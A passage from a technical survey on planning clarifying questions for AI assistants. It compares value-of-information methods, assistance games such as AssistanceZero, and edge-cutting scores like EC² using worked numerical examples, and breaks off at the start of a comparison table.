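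In a dialogue, the same fault would make every question appear to reveal the intent, so the agent would choose the least burdensome question, whatever it was about. Boutilier's averaging has the same fault. Sunberg and Kochenderfer solved the problem by having the planner check how likely each sampled state was to produce the observation. A dialogue planner could similarly score all its hypotheses against each simulated answer, or group answers that mean the same thing. Dong and colleagues' yes/no and multiple-choice questions avoid the problem.

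### When the benefit comes late

A planner that relies on sampling can also overlook a question that becomes useful only much later. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) tested POMCP, a sampling-based planner, on an agent that starts in one of two identical-looking hallways. Each hallway has a goal worth 100 and a trap worth −100, but their positions are swapped between the two. A sign in a side corridor shows which hallway the agent is in, but the agent has to make several more moves before it can use this information.

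POMCP runs more simulations of options that have already done well. At first, visiting the sign seems only to add steps. A simulation shows the value of the visit only if the agent then makes the right series of moves, and the number of possible series grows exponentially with the delay. Pokharel points out that an assistant faces a similar problem at the start of a long task, when it should ask about the user's goal even though the benefit comes many steps later.

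To address this, he added a bonus for options that lead to a large fall in entropy, even one further down the tree. The bonus shrinks as the planner simulates an option more often. In the shorter of two hallways, the bonus raised the average total reward from 4.85 to 82.35, out of a possible 88. In the longer one, the agent reached the goal 95 per cent of the time with the bonus and 62 per cent without it. But the agent with the bonus also made many unnecessary moves, and when later rewards counted for less, it scored slightly worse than POMCP (−0.09 compared with 5.51).

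Pokharel tested only this navigation problem, which has no user to question. In a dialogue, an entropy bonus could at first favour irrelevant questions, until the planner had run enough simulations to find that the answers changed nothing. Clarifying dialogues are also usually shorter than a walk down the hallway, so a planner may find the benefit more easily.

But even a short delay can matter when there are many possible questions. In the example of the user who wants one of 1,024 documents, suppose the agent tries to maximize its chance of naming the right one. If it plans three questions, asking about the code and then asking two coded questions gives it 4 chances in 1,024, the same as asking about three single documents. If it plans four, the coded plan gives it 8 chances and asking about single documents gives it 5. The agent therefore has to look four questions ahead to see that the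 code is worth asking about. A full tree of that depth has about 18 trillion leaves. If the agent simulated the code question and then chose the next three at random, all three would be coded questions less than once in a million tries.

### Spreading the cost over many users

All this computation can be reasonable if many users share the result. Boutilier's system does nearly all of its work before the first user arrives, and the same solution works for any starting belief. Spread over 10,000 users, the 3.3 hours of computation would come to about 1.2 seconds each. A telephone booking line or a prenatal testing service could easily justify that, because it helps many people make the same decision.

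The argument is weaker for an assistant that accepts any request in ordinary language. REVOIR generates new hypotheses and questions for each conversation, so formulas for choosing a resort won't help it choose a file. Even in a fixed problem, the designer may need to run the solver again if the penalty for asking a question rises or users make more mistakes than expected. Doshi and Roy note that long computation times make it harder to adjust a policy as new data come in.

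Researchers can instead train a language model to choose the questions, which moves the computation for planning into training. *IntentRL* takes this approach, as does *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), in which the model can think, ask a question or give its final answer. The model bases each choice on the conversation so far, without calculating an explicit belief. During training, it produces a group of complete attempts at the same request with a fixed simulated user, and the training method makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In its standard form, the method credits every part of an attempt for the overall result. It can therefore reward a context question for the useful question that follows, even if the answer to the context question changed nothing.

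A trained model may also be able to apply what it has learned to new requests, which Boutilier's formulas can't do. But training can reward a preparatory question only if some of the practice dialogues include both that question and the right follow-up. POMCP had the same difficulty in the hallway. The difficulty is worst for long or unusual sequences, where planning could help most.

The trained model is also harder to adjust. If the penalty for a mistake increases tenfold, Dong and colleagues' one-step agent can use the new value in its next calculation. A model trained with one set of rewards has no such value to update, so it may need more training unless its designers varied the stakes during the original training.

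## Planning questions together with actions

So far, the agent has asked all its questions before taking one final action. In many tasks, it can also ask questions between actions. A robot baking a pie can make the crust, ask about the filling and carry on baking. It can also learn by watching what the user takes out of the fridge. It therefore has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask.

### The assistance game

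Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled such tasks as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The world is in some state s, such as the contents of a kitchen. The human knows the intent θ and the assistant doesn't. At each time step, the human takes an action a_H and the assistant takes an action a_R. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the world moves to a new state. Their shared aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

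E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Planning for two players at once is difficult, so the assistant usually starts from a fixed model of the human, π_H(a_H | s, θ). This gives the probability that a human with intent θ takes each action in state s. The human then becomes a predictable part of the environment, apart from the hidden θ, and the assistant faces a POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this an assistance POMDP and credit the reduction to Shah and co-authors (2020). After each human action, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

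b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

This is the same update as in a dialogue, except that anything the human does can now serve as an answer. The Bellman equation still applies, but "act now" becomes a choice among many physical actions, most of which don't end the task. Each question takes up time steps that could have gone to physical actions, so one drawback of asking is that it delays that work.

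Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include both messages and physical actions in their conversational game, but in their household experiment REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking.

### Working first and asking later

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes what an assistant gains from this kind of planning. It compares the approach with reward learning, in which one part of a system works out what the human wants and another part then acts on the result without asking further questions.

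In an interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies need the same crust. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie. A reward-learning system can't form this plan, because the part that bakes can't ask questions.

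Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice will be home in an hour. The three fillings are equally likely. The right pie is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Each hour until the pie is ready subtracts 1, and so does asking the question.

- Guess the filling and start now: 10/3 − 2 = 1.33.
- Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie: 10 − 3 − 1 = 6.
- Make the crust, ask, then finish the pie: 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.

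The robot can find the third plan only if it values making the crust by what it can do afterwards, including asking Alice. The early work doesn't have to suit every intent. If cherry pie needed a different crust, then one time in three the robot would waste its first crust and finish an hour later. Starting early would still be better unless the wasted ingredients cost more than 2.

### Questions that may never matter

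Shah also imagined a household robot that tries to learn everything its owner wants before it starts work. It asks what time she likes to have dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All her answers would tell the robot something about her preferences, but it will probably never need some of them. A robot that plans its questions together with its actions can put off the question about aliens until it is likely to need the answer.

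An agent that uses EVOI wouldn't ask about Mars either, because the tiny chance of an invasion makes the answer almost worthless. The one-step rule has more trouble with situations that are fairly likely but not certain.

Suppose an assistant is copying a user's files to a new computer. It has a 0.5 probability of finding two versions of the same report, in which case the user will have to say which one to keep. Asking the question has a penalty of 1. The answer is worth 5 if there are two versions and nothing if there is only one.

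- Ask before copying: 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5.
- Start copying and ask only if a second version turns up: 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2.0.

The question's EVOI at the start is 2.5, more than the penalty for asking, so an assistant following the one-step rule asks it immediately. Under this rule, the assistant compares asking now only with never asking. Waiting is better because the assistant still gets the same answer whenever it needs one, and the user avoids an unnecessary question half the time.

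The next table varies the probability of finding a second version.

| Probability of two versions | Ask now | Wait and see | What the one-step rule does at the start | Loss from the one-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | Starts copying | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Asks | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Asks | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 | Asks | 0.1 |

In the first row, the rule leads to the better plan by accident. The agent starts copying because the question doesn't seem worthwhile, and if it finds a second version, it recalculates and asks. The rule does worst when the question only just seems worth asking. If p is the probability that the situation arises and c is the penalty for asking, asking too early loses (1 − p) · c, which is always less than c. But these small losses add up. A household robot with twenty independent questions like this one, each with p = 0.5, would ask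 ten unnecessary ones on average.

All of this assumes that delaying the question does no harm. If the delay always carries a penalty, the two plans are equally good when the penalty is 0.5, and asking now is better when it is larger. If the delay does harm only when there are two versions, perhaps because the copying stops until the user replies, the penalty applies half as often, so the plans are equally good when it is 1. In general, waiting is better than asking now if the expected penalty is less than (1 − p) · c.

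This condition doesn't depend on the value of the answer, so high stakes alone are no reason to ask early. They matter if the user might be unavailable later. In the original example, asking first is better if the chance of that is more than 25 per cent. If the answer were worth 50 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent.

### Watching instead of asking

The assistant may not need to ask, because the user's behaviour also provides information. In another of Shah's examples, a robot starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. When it notices the user collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward-learning system could learn from watching the user bake one cake and help with the next, but an assistant that learns while it works can help with the first.

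Suppose the robot thinks the user is making a salad with probability 0.7 or a pie with probability 0.3. Fetching the right equipment is worth 1 and fetching the wrong equipment is worth −1, so fetching the salad equipment now has an expected value of 0.4. Asking a question first subtracts 0.5 but would always lead to the right choice, for a net value of 0.5. Since this is higher than 0.4, the robot asks under the one-step rule.

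But the user is about to take something out of the cupboard. Someone making a pie takes flour next 60 per cent of the time, and someone making a salad only 5 per cent. If the robot sees flour, the probability of a pie rises to 0.84. If it sees anything else, the probability of a salad rises to 0.85. Watching first and then acting is worth 0.69 on average, and a question afterwards would no longer be worth asking. So watching is better than asking if the delay lowers that value by less than 0.19. The robot can avoid wasting time by loading the dishwasher while it watches, since the user will want clean dishes either way.

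### AssistanceZero

Shah said the 2020 paper considers how an optimal assistant would behave, not how to build one. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the few assistance games researchers had explored before theirs were simple grid worlds with about ten possible intents or fewer. Their own game has more than 10^400 possible intents.

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. A human player can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't. A correct block earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. Breaking a wrong block earns the point back.

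The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It never asks a verbal question, and it has to work out the design from what the human builds and breaks.

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next.
2. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and their rewards. It resembles POMCP, except that the assistant has to learn its model of the game.
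3. The assistant acts on the result of the search. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network to predict the goal, the human's actions and future rewards more accurately, and to choose the actions that the search preferred.

The AssistanceZero paper compares its assistant with three other kinds. One learned by trial and error with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't plan explicitly. A second predicted what the human would do next and did it when confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The third started from the second and learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

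The table gives averages over simulated games. The first four rows use a human model that imitates recorded players, and the last four use one that combines imitation with planning.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human's building actions | House built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, best version | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
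| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

An assistant that doesn't know the design usually places the wrong block. Early in training, the PPO assistant therefore mainly learned that building loses points, and it ended up building little or nothing. AssistanceZero did better by learning to predict the design separately from choosing its actions. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the tree search after training, so the network had already learned to make good choices without it.

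Real players then built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1, and the human expert at 4.0. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it would break the other extra blocks itself.

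These results show that an assistant can plan usefully even with an enormous number of possible intents. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from looking further ahead, because PPO and AssistanceZero differ in several ways and the comparison doesn't include a planner that looks only one step ahead. Mistakes in this game also do little harm beyond the time it takes to remove a wrong block, so the assistant can build something and wait for a correction, much as REVOIR did when users could correct its replies. It would have more reason to ask questions in a task where mistakes were irreversible.

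Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same method to language models by treating chat messages as actions. They expect that a model trained on whole conversations would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, especially if users couldn't explain the task in one or two messages.

### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero has no guarantee that its choices are close to the best possible. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simpler game that the same two players repeat many times. In each round, the human sees their current preference and takes one action. The assistant sees that action and responds with one of its own. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the preference and the two actions.

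The human's action therefore earns some reward directly and also serves as a signal to the assistant. The two players don't begin with a shared language, so they have to learn over many rounds what each signal means.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight. Their algorithms earn at least 63 per cent of that pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes only about four times as many rounds.

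The 63 per cent guarantee comes from submodularity, as it did for the one-step rule. The assistant's policy is a list with one response for each human action, and the human uses whichever response suits their preference best, so another good response adds less when the list already has several. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which is about as unlikely as P = NP.

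But the guarantee has little bearing on clarifying questions. Each player acts only once per round, so the assistant can't ask a question and hear the answer before it acts. The preferences may change between rounds, but they can't depend on what the assistant did earlier. The human also has to follow a particular algorithm, which calculates what both players would do under a central plan and then carries out the human's part. Real users won't behave like this, even if they want the assistant to succeed.

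### When the human is teaching

A fixed model of the human may also be wrong because people change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them. Suppose an assistant asks a user to name a restaurant they would enjoy. The user is equally likely to want only Italian food or to like Italian and Spanish food equally. A literal user who likes both will name an Italian restaurant half the time. A user trying to teach the assistant will name a Spanish one, because an Italian one would be misleading.

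If the assistant expects a literal user and hears the name of an Italian restaurant, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to the user wanting only Italian food. If the user is teaching, this is too cautious and may lead to an unnecessary question. The opposite mistake is more serious. An assistant that expects a teacher will be certain that the user wants only Italian food, so it will see no value in asking another question. If the user was answering literally, it will be wrong one time in three.

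One reply is to plan for both players together, so that the assistant expects the human to teach. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who acts as if alone is generally not the best partner in an assistance game. They also showed how to turn the search for the best pair of policies into a POMDP without first fixing the human's policy.

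That POMDP is much larger, because each of its moves includes a rule for what the human would do under every possible intent. With five human actions and ten intents, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially smaller by using the human's knowledge of the intent. The method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the solutions it found, the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the result was better for the human.

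A fixed human model can also include teaching. Laidlaw and colleagues based their human models on recordings of people building both alone and with an assistant. A model that used the game's history predicted these people's actions better than one that used only the current state. The real players in the later study were free to adapt to AssistanceZero, and it still helped them. This is encouraging, but a verbal answer can be much more ambiguous than a player breaking a misplaced block.

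Deliberately misleading answers are a different problem. In an assistance game, a human who understands the assistant has nothing to gain by misleading it, because the two share the same reward. This may not be true if the assistant also serves other people. A shopper might understate their budget if they suspect the assistant will use it to sell them something more expensive. In *2020 Progress Report*, a review of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell (2020) mentions unpublished research on giving people an incentive to be honest when a system serves several of them.

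Sometimes the user doesn't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that helps a person who is still learning which of several options is best. In simulations, an assistant with an accurate model of how the person learns improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies tested. But when the assistant assumed that the person already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes, the person could do worse than with no help.

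An assistant has another reason to put off a question when it can expect the user to learn. If trying an option or two would cut the user's error rate from three in ten to one in ten, the same question, at the stakes in the original Sam example, would be worth 4 instead of nothing.

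## Repairing the one-step rule

Planning whole dialogues takes a lot of computation, most of it on conversations that never happen. An agent can reduce this by still choosing one question at a time but changing the calculation behind each choice. It can replace EVOI with a score that also rewards preparatory questions, or keep EVOI and apply it to small groups of questions.

### Cutting links between intents

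Each action has a decision region, the set of intents for which it is the best choice. In the resort example, each package is best for one of the six pairs of resorts, so there are six regions of one pair each. The hotel has no region because one of the packages is always better, whatever the client's tastes. The agent has learned enough once all the intents still possible lie in a single region.

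Golovin and colleagues, who devised the coded documents problem, based a score on this idea and called their method equivalence class edge cutting, or EC².

1. The agent links every two intents that call for different actions.
2. It gives each link a weight, the product of the two intents' starting probabilities.
3. An answer cuts a link if it rules out the intent at either end. The agent asks the question with the highest expected weight cut per unit of cost.
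4. It removes the links that the real answer cuts and repeats, until none remain.

The resort example has 15 links, each with weight 1/36, for a total weight of 0.417. If the assistant asks about resort 2, the client says yes a third of the time. A "yes" leaves two possible pairs and cuts 14 links, while a "no" leaves four pairs and cuts nine links. The expected weight cut is therefore (1/3)(14/36) + (2/3)(9/36) = 0.296, although the question's EVOI is 0.

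| Answers so far | Links left | Question chosen by EC² | Expected weight cut | EVOI of that question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Any resort | 0.296 | 0 |
| "Yes" to resort 2 | 1 | Resort 1 or 3 | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| "No" to resort 2 | 6 | Resort 4, 5 or 6 | 0.139 | 0 |

The last row shows a second difference from EVOI. After a "no", an agent that maximizes EVOI would ask about resort 1 or 3, which has a one-in-four chance of settling the matter immediately. EC² selects a question that splits the four remaining pairs evenly, which is better in the long run. An assistant using EC² therefore follows the best plan, asking 2.67 questions on average for a net value of 0.90.

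The agent can compute the total weight of the links without listing them. If P_i is the probability of region i, the total is ½(1 − Σ P_i²), and a similar formula gives the weight left after each answer. The time needed to score a question then grows in proportion to the number of intents instead of its square.

Generalized binary search would do just as well in the resort example, because no two resorts call for the same package. EC² has an advantage when many intents share an action. Suppose a user wants one of 100 equally likely reports, and only report 100 is confidential. The agent must decide whether to ask for approval before sending the report, and each question can check only one report. Every question rules out the same amount of probability, so generalized binary search might go through the other 99 reports first and need about 50 questions on average. With EC², the only links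 are between report 100 and the others. Asking about report 100 cuts all 99 links, while asking about any other report cuts about two on average.

EC² also solves the other two examples where EVOI failed. In the project example, "Which project?" cuts a weight of 0.246 and "Does project 1 need approval?" cuts 0.188, so the assistant asks the context question first and finishes in two questions. With the 1,024 coded documents, the question about the code and each coded question all cut 75 per cent of the weight, while "Is it document 37?" cuts only 0.3 per cent. The agent finishes in 11 questions instead of about 512.

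The score works in these cases because it rewards an answer for ruling out any linked intent, even if the answer leaves the probability of each action unchanged. For the same reason, it can reward irrelevant questions. Suppose a report could be for any of four equally likely people and have any of three equally likely purposes, but the purpose makes no difference to what the agent should do. Asking whether the recipient is one of the first two people cuts a weight of 0.313. Asking about the purpose cuts 0.333, so the agent asks about the purpose first.

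Golovin and colleagues also tested a faster approximation, EffECXtive, which compares the probabilities of the regions before and after each answer:

Σ_y p(y | q) · Σ_i P(region i | y)² − Σ_i P(region i)²

Under this score, the question about the purpose is worth 0. Unfortunately, so is the question about the code, because its answer doesn't change the probability of any document.

### What the guarantee is worth

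The weight cut by EC² is adaptive submodular, which gives the method a guarantee that EVOI lacks. Golovin and colleagues proved that the average cost of reaching a decision is at most (2 ln(1/p) + 1) times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely intent. In the resort example, this factor is 4.6.

However, they relied on Golovin and Krause's original cost theorem, whose proof was flawed. The later bound by Al-Thani and colleagues also covers this score, but its factor is four times as large. For the resorts the factor is 18, even though the method finds the best plan there. For the coded documents it is 65, which would allow 715 questions, more than the one-step rule needs. The theorem is useful because the factor grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so EC² can't fall further and further behind the way EVOI does.

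### When answers are unreliable

If users make mistakes, an answer may not rule out any intent, so it may not cut any links. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that some links can then survive even after the agent has asked every question. Golovin and colleagues avoid this by linking complete lists of answers instead of intents. Two lists are linked if the agent would act differently after hearing one than after hearing the other.

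In the example where the user answers "Which Sam?" wrongly three times in ten, the agent might have two wordings of the question. Only the list of answers "Brandt, Brandt" would then make it send the report to Brandt. That list has a probability of 0.21, so its links to the other three lists have a total weight of 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.166. The first question is expected to reduce this weight by 0.147. If the answer is "Adler", no links remain and the agent sends the report to Adler. If it is "Brandt", the agent asks again. The one-step rule missed this plan, which has a net value of 4.26 instead of 4.

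The number of lists doubles with every yes/no question, so ten questions give 1,024 lists and thirty give about a billion. Chen, Renders and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information*, dealt with this problem in a system that asks customers about faults in their phones and then recommends a solution. They generate the most likely lists first and stop when these cover nearly all the probability. Random sampling can be much slower. For four hypotheses with probabilities of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, they calculate that random sampling takes 174 samples on average to be 99 per cent sure of covering 98 per cent of the probability, while taking the hypotheses in order of probability takes only three. On their troubleshooting data, the system reduced the average cost by 16 per cent compared with commonly used rules.

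Another option is to weaken links instead of cutting them. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) use a score that does this in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* to choose training examples for neural networks. They estimate the score from random pairs of hypotheses, so they don't need a complete list of hypotheses. Under their formula, an answer of "Adler" from the unreliable user would leave the link between the two Sams at 43 per cent of its previous strength.

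An experiment by Golovin and colleagues suggests that EVOI can do very badly when answers are unreliable. They simulated 1,000 people choosing between lotteries and used each method to identify which of four economic theories described a person's choices. EVOI and generalized binary search both did significantly worse than asking questions at random. EffECXtive did best, ahead of information gain, but when they also made the details of each theory uncertain, information gain was marginally ahead.

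### When several actions would do

EC² requires each intent to belong to exactly one region. In practice, a user who wants a horror film might be happy with any of several, so the regions overlap.

Links between pairs of intents can then miss a conflict. Suppose a group might want Italian, Spanish or Greek food. One restaurant serves Italian and Spanish, another Spanish and Greek, and a third Greek and Italian. Some restaurant suits each pair of intents, so no intents are linked, but no restaurant suits all three. Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, solved this by linking sets of k intents that no single action suits. The weight of a set is the product of its members' probabilities, and an answer cuts the set if it rules out any member. The set size k is usually one more than the largest number of actions that suit a single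 intent, so it is 3 for the restaurants. They call the method hyperedge cutting, and it is the same as EC² when k = 2.

They tested it on a database of 1,682 films. The system showed pairs of films to a simulated user, who always picked the one closer to a hidden target film. Each film belonged to one or more categories, and the system had to find a category that contained the target. The table gives the average number of questions.

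| Method | 8 categories, each film in 2 | 12 categories, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| EC², with each film assigned to one of its categories | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Generalized binary search | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| One-step EVOI | 10.3 | 8.8 |

Hyperedge cutting needed 35 to 40 per cent fewer questions than EVOI. This difference comes entirely from the choice of questions, because the search continued until the system found a suitable category. An agent that could stop early might lose more with EVOI, as in the resort example, or it might avoid some questions that weren't worth asking.

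In a second test, a simulated robot felt for a button before pushing it. EVOI did about as well as hyperedge cutting and clearly better than EC². Javdani and colleagues think EVOI did well because two or three touches were usually enough.

Hyperedge cutting can take much longer to compute when the regions overlap heavily. With 12 film categories, the time rose from 0.07 seconds at k = 3 to 2.5 seconds at k = 4 and almost two minutes at k = 5. Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015), in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, developed a faster method called DiRECt. It creates a separate EC² problem for each action, which links the intents that the action suits to those it doesn't. (The remaining intents also have links between them if different sets of actions suit them.) If f_i is the fraction of the weight cut in problem i, the combined score is

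1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m)

The score reaches 1 as soon as any one of the m problems has no links left, because the agent then knows a suitable action. If one problem is half solved and another is 80 per cent solved, the two give a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. This score is also adaptive submodular, but the guarantee gets weaker as the number of problems increases. Actions whose regions don't overlap can share a problem, which reduces that number.

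DiRECt asked slightly more questions about films than hyperedge cutting and fewer than the other methods, while running much faster. When each film belonged to five categories, hyperedge cutting hadn't chosen a question after an hour. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on data about protecting a population of whooping cranes, with eight possible causes of breeding failure and seven strategies. They allowed up to one wrong test result, and DiRECt and hyperedge cutting both did significantly better than EVOI. On a larger version of the robot problem, EVOI again did about as well as DiRECt.

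### Stakes and stopping

These scores leave out how much a mistake matters. Suppose an assistant is ordering a present. The user is equally likely to want red or blue wrapping paper, and the wrong colour reduces utility by 0.1. The parcel has a 90 per cent chance of being meant for the user's home and a 10 per cent chance of being meant for the office, and the wrong address reduces utility by 20. The EVOI is 2 for asking about the address and 0.05 for asking about the colour. But the EC² score is 0.27 for the colour and only 0.11 for the address, because the two colours are more evenly balanced. An assistant using EC² would therefore ask about the colour first. If the user answered only that question, the assistant would send the parcel to the user's home with a 10 per cent chance that the address was wrong.

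DiRECt partly corrects this by treating an action as suitable if its utility is within a tolerance ε of the best. With a tolerance of 0.1, either colour is acceptable, so the assistant asks about the address. But the score still treats all mistakes larger than the tolerance alike, whether they reduce utility by 0.2 or 20.

The scores also don't determine when to stop. Chen and colleagues kept utility and cost separate because in fields such as medicine they may not have a common unit. Their agent looks for the lowest-cost way to reach a nearly optimal action, without considering whether reaching it is worth the cost.

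Suppose the agent in the two-Sams example has nine wordings of "Which Sam?", each with a penalty of 1. Under EC², it keeps asking until the remaining answers couldn't change its decision, which takes 6.2 questions on average. It picks the right Sam 90 per cent of the time, but its net value is only 1.8, compared with 4 for acting immediately and 4.43 for the best plan. With more wordings available, it would ask more questions.

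A separate stopping rule, such as the prenatal testing system's threshold for the expected loss, would help. For the two Sams, any threshold from about 3.2 to just under 6 would make the agent stop once it was 84 per cent sure, as the best unlimited plan does. But the designer can find that range only by working out the best plan or by trying different thresholds on simulated users.

### Valuing growing groups of questions

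The second kind of repair keeps EVOI, so it still accounts for the stakes and the cost of asking. Heckerman and colleagues proposed a simple version for medical expert systems. The agent first calculates the net value of each question on its own and asks the best one if its value is positive. If none is positive, it doesn't stop yet.

1. It ranks the questions by net value, from highest to lowest.
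2. It calculates the net value of asking the first two questions, then the first three, and so on down the list.
3. If any of these groups has a positive net value, it asks the first question on the list, hears the answer and starts again. Otherwise, it acts.

With 20 questions, the agent has to check only 20 groups, rather than about a million possible subsets. Valuing a large group is still hard, because 20 yes/no answers have over a million combinations. For decisions between two actions, Heckerman and colleagues use the weights of evidence described earlier. When the answers are independent given the hypothesis, their total weight approximately follows a normal distribution. The agent can therefore use the mean and variance of each weight to estimate how often the total will pass the threshold for acting.

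This shortcut requires the hypothesis and the action to have only two values each. Heckerman and colleagues suggest simplifying larger problems, for example by asking only whether a disease is benign or malignant. They published no tests of the method and hoped that others would compare it with the one-step rule.

In the resort example, the assistant has to calculate the value of each group of questions directly, which is easy because there are few possible answers. All six questions have a net value of −0.02, so they tie in the ranking. If the first two questions are about neighbouring resorts, asking both raises the value of acting from 0.75 to 0.85, a gain of 0.10 for a cost of 0.04. Any other pair leaves the value at 0.75. A random order puts two neighbours first only 40 per cent of the time, so an assistant that checked only the first pair would usually act without asking anything.

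The full method then checks larger groups of questions and always finds a group worth asking. Even in the worst order, which starts with resorts 2, 4 and 6, the fourth question raises the value to 0.88, for a cost of 0.08. The assistant therefore asks a first question and can then follow the one-step rule, for a net value of 0.893, almost the same as the best plan's.

The order matters more when the penalty per question is higher. At 0.045 per question, resorts 2 and 3 are still worth asking about as a pair, and the full plan has a net gain of 0.08 over booking the hotel. But if the list begins with resorts 2, 4 and 6, none of the groups built up in list order has a positive value, so the assistant books the hotel.

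The method also calculates a group's net value as if the agent will ask every question in it. For the unreliable user, the two wordings of "Which Sam?" have a joint EVOI of 1.68 and a total penalty of 2, so the method rejects them. But the agent would often skip the second question, which makes the plan worthwhile. The method would accept the pair only if the penalty for each question were below 0.84.

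### Semi-myopic schemes

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2009) generalizes this idea. An agent has to choose one of several items of unknown value and can pay for imprecise measurements first. It considers every group of measurements that satisfies some constraint, finds the group with the highest net value and makes the best single measurement in that group. Then it repeats the process. The constraint determines how much the agent has to compute.

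- Pure myopic: one measurement at a time, which is the one-step rule.
- Blinkered: any number of measurements, all of the same item.
- Omni-myopic: any number of items, but at most one measurement of each.
- Exhaustive: every possible group.

In a dialogue, a blinkered agent would consider several questions about the same detail, such as different wordings of "Which Sam?", while an omni-myopic agent would consider one question about each of several details.

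Tolpin and Shimony became interested in this problem while choosing settings for imaging machines. Their one-step agent almost never tested the settings it knew least about, because a single imprecise measurement couldn't make one of them look best. They give a simplified example with one safe item, worth 0.5, and one uncertain item, worth either 0 or 1. The benefit of each extra measurement rises until the third and then falls. If each measurement subtracts a certain amount from the payoff, the one-step agent measures nothing, although a short series would be worthwhile.

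In simulated problems with five items and up to ten measurements, the blinkered scheme improved the net result by 0.20 over the one-step rule, averaged across the 16 reported combinations of measurement cost and precision. The omni-myopic scheme improved it by only 0.02. Checking every group improved on the blinkered scheme by 0.03 but took exponentially more work. In one combination, with low measurement cost and relatively high precision, the blinkered scheme did worse than the one-step rule by 0.15.

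These items were independent. When Tolpin and Shimony made each item's value depend on its neighbour's, the omni-myopic scheme improved and eventually outperformed the blinkered one. A designer therefore needs some idea of which questions are likely to be useful together before choosing the constraint. In the resort example, a blinkered agent would ask nothing, because the client's answers are reliable enough that repeating a question adds little, and the useful groups of questions are about neighbouring resorts.

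The blinkered scheme has two limited guarantees. If only one item is uncertain and the agent stops with m measurements left, the best plan could gain at most m × c more, where c is the utility lost per measurement. If measuring loses no utility but the number of measurements is limited, and measurements of different items aren't complementary, the scheme gets at least 1/n of the best possible value, where n is the number of items. Neither guarantee is much use for a dialogue in which answers to different questions are worth more together than separately.

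### How the repairs compare

The next table gives the net value of each approach in the earlier examples. For the coded documents, naming the right one adds 1 to the net value and each question subtracts 0.02.

| Example | One-step EVOI | EC² | Growing groups | Best plan |
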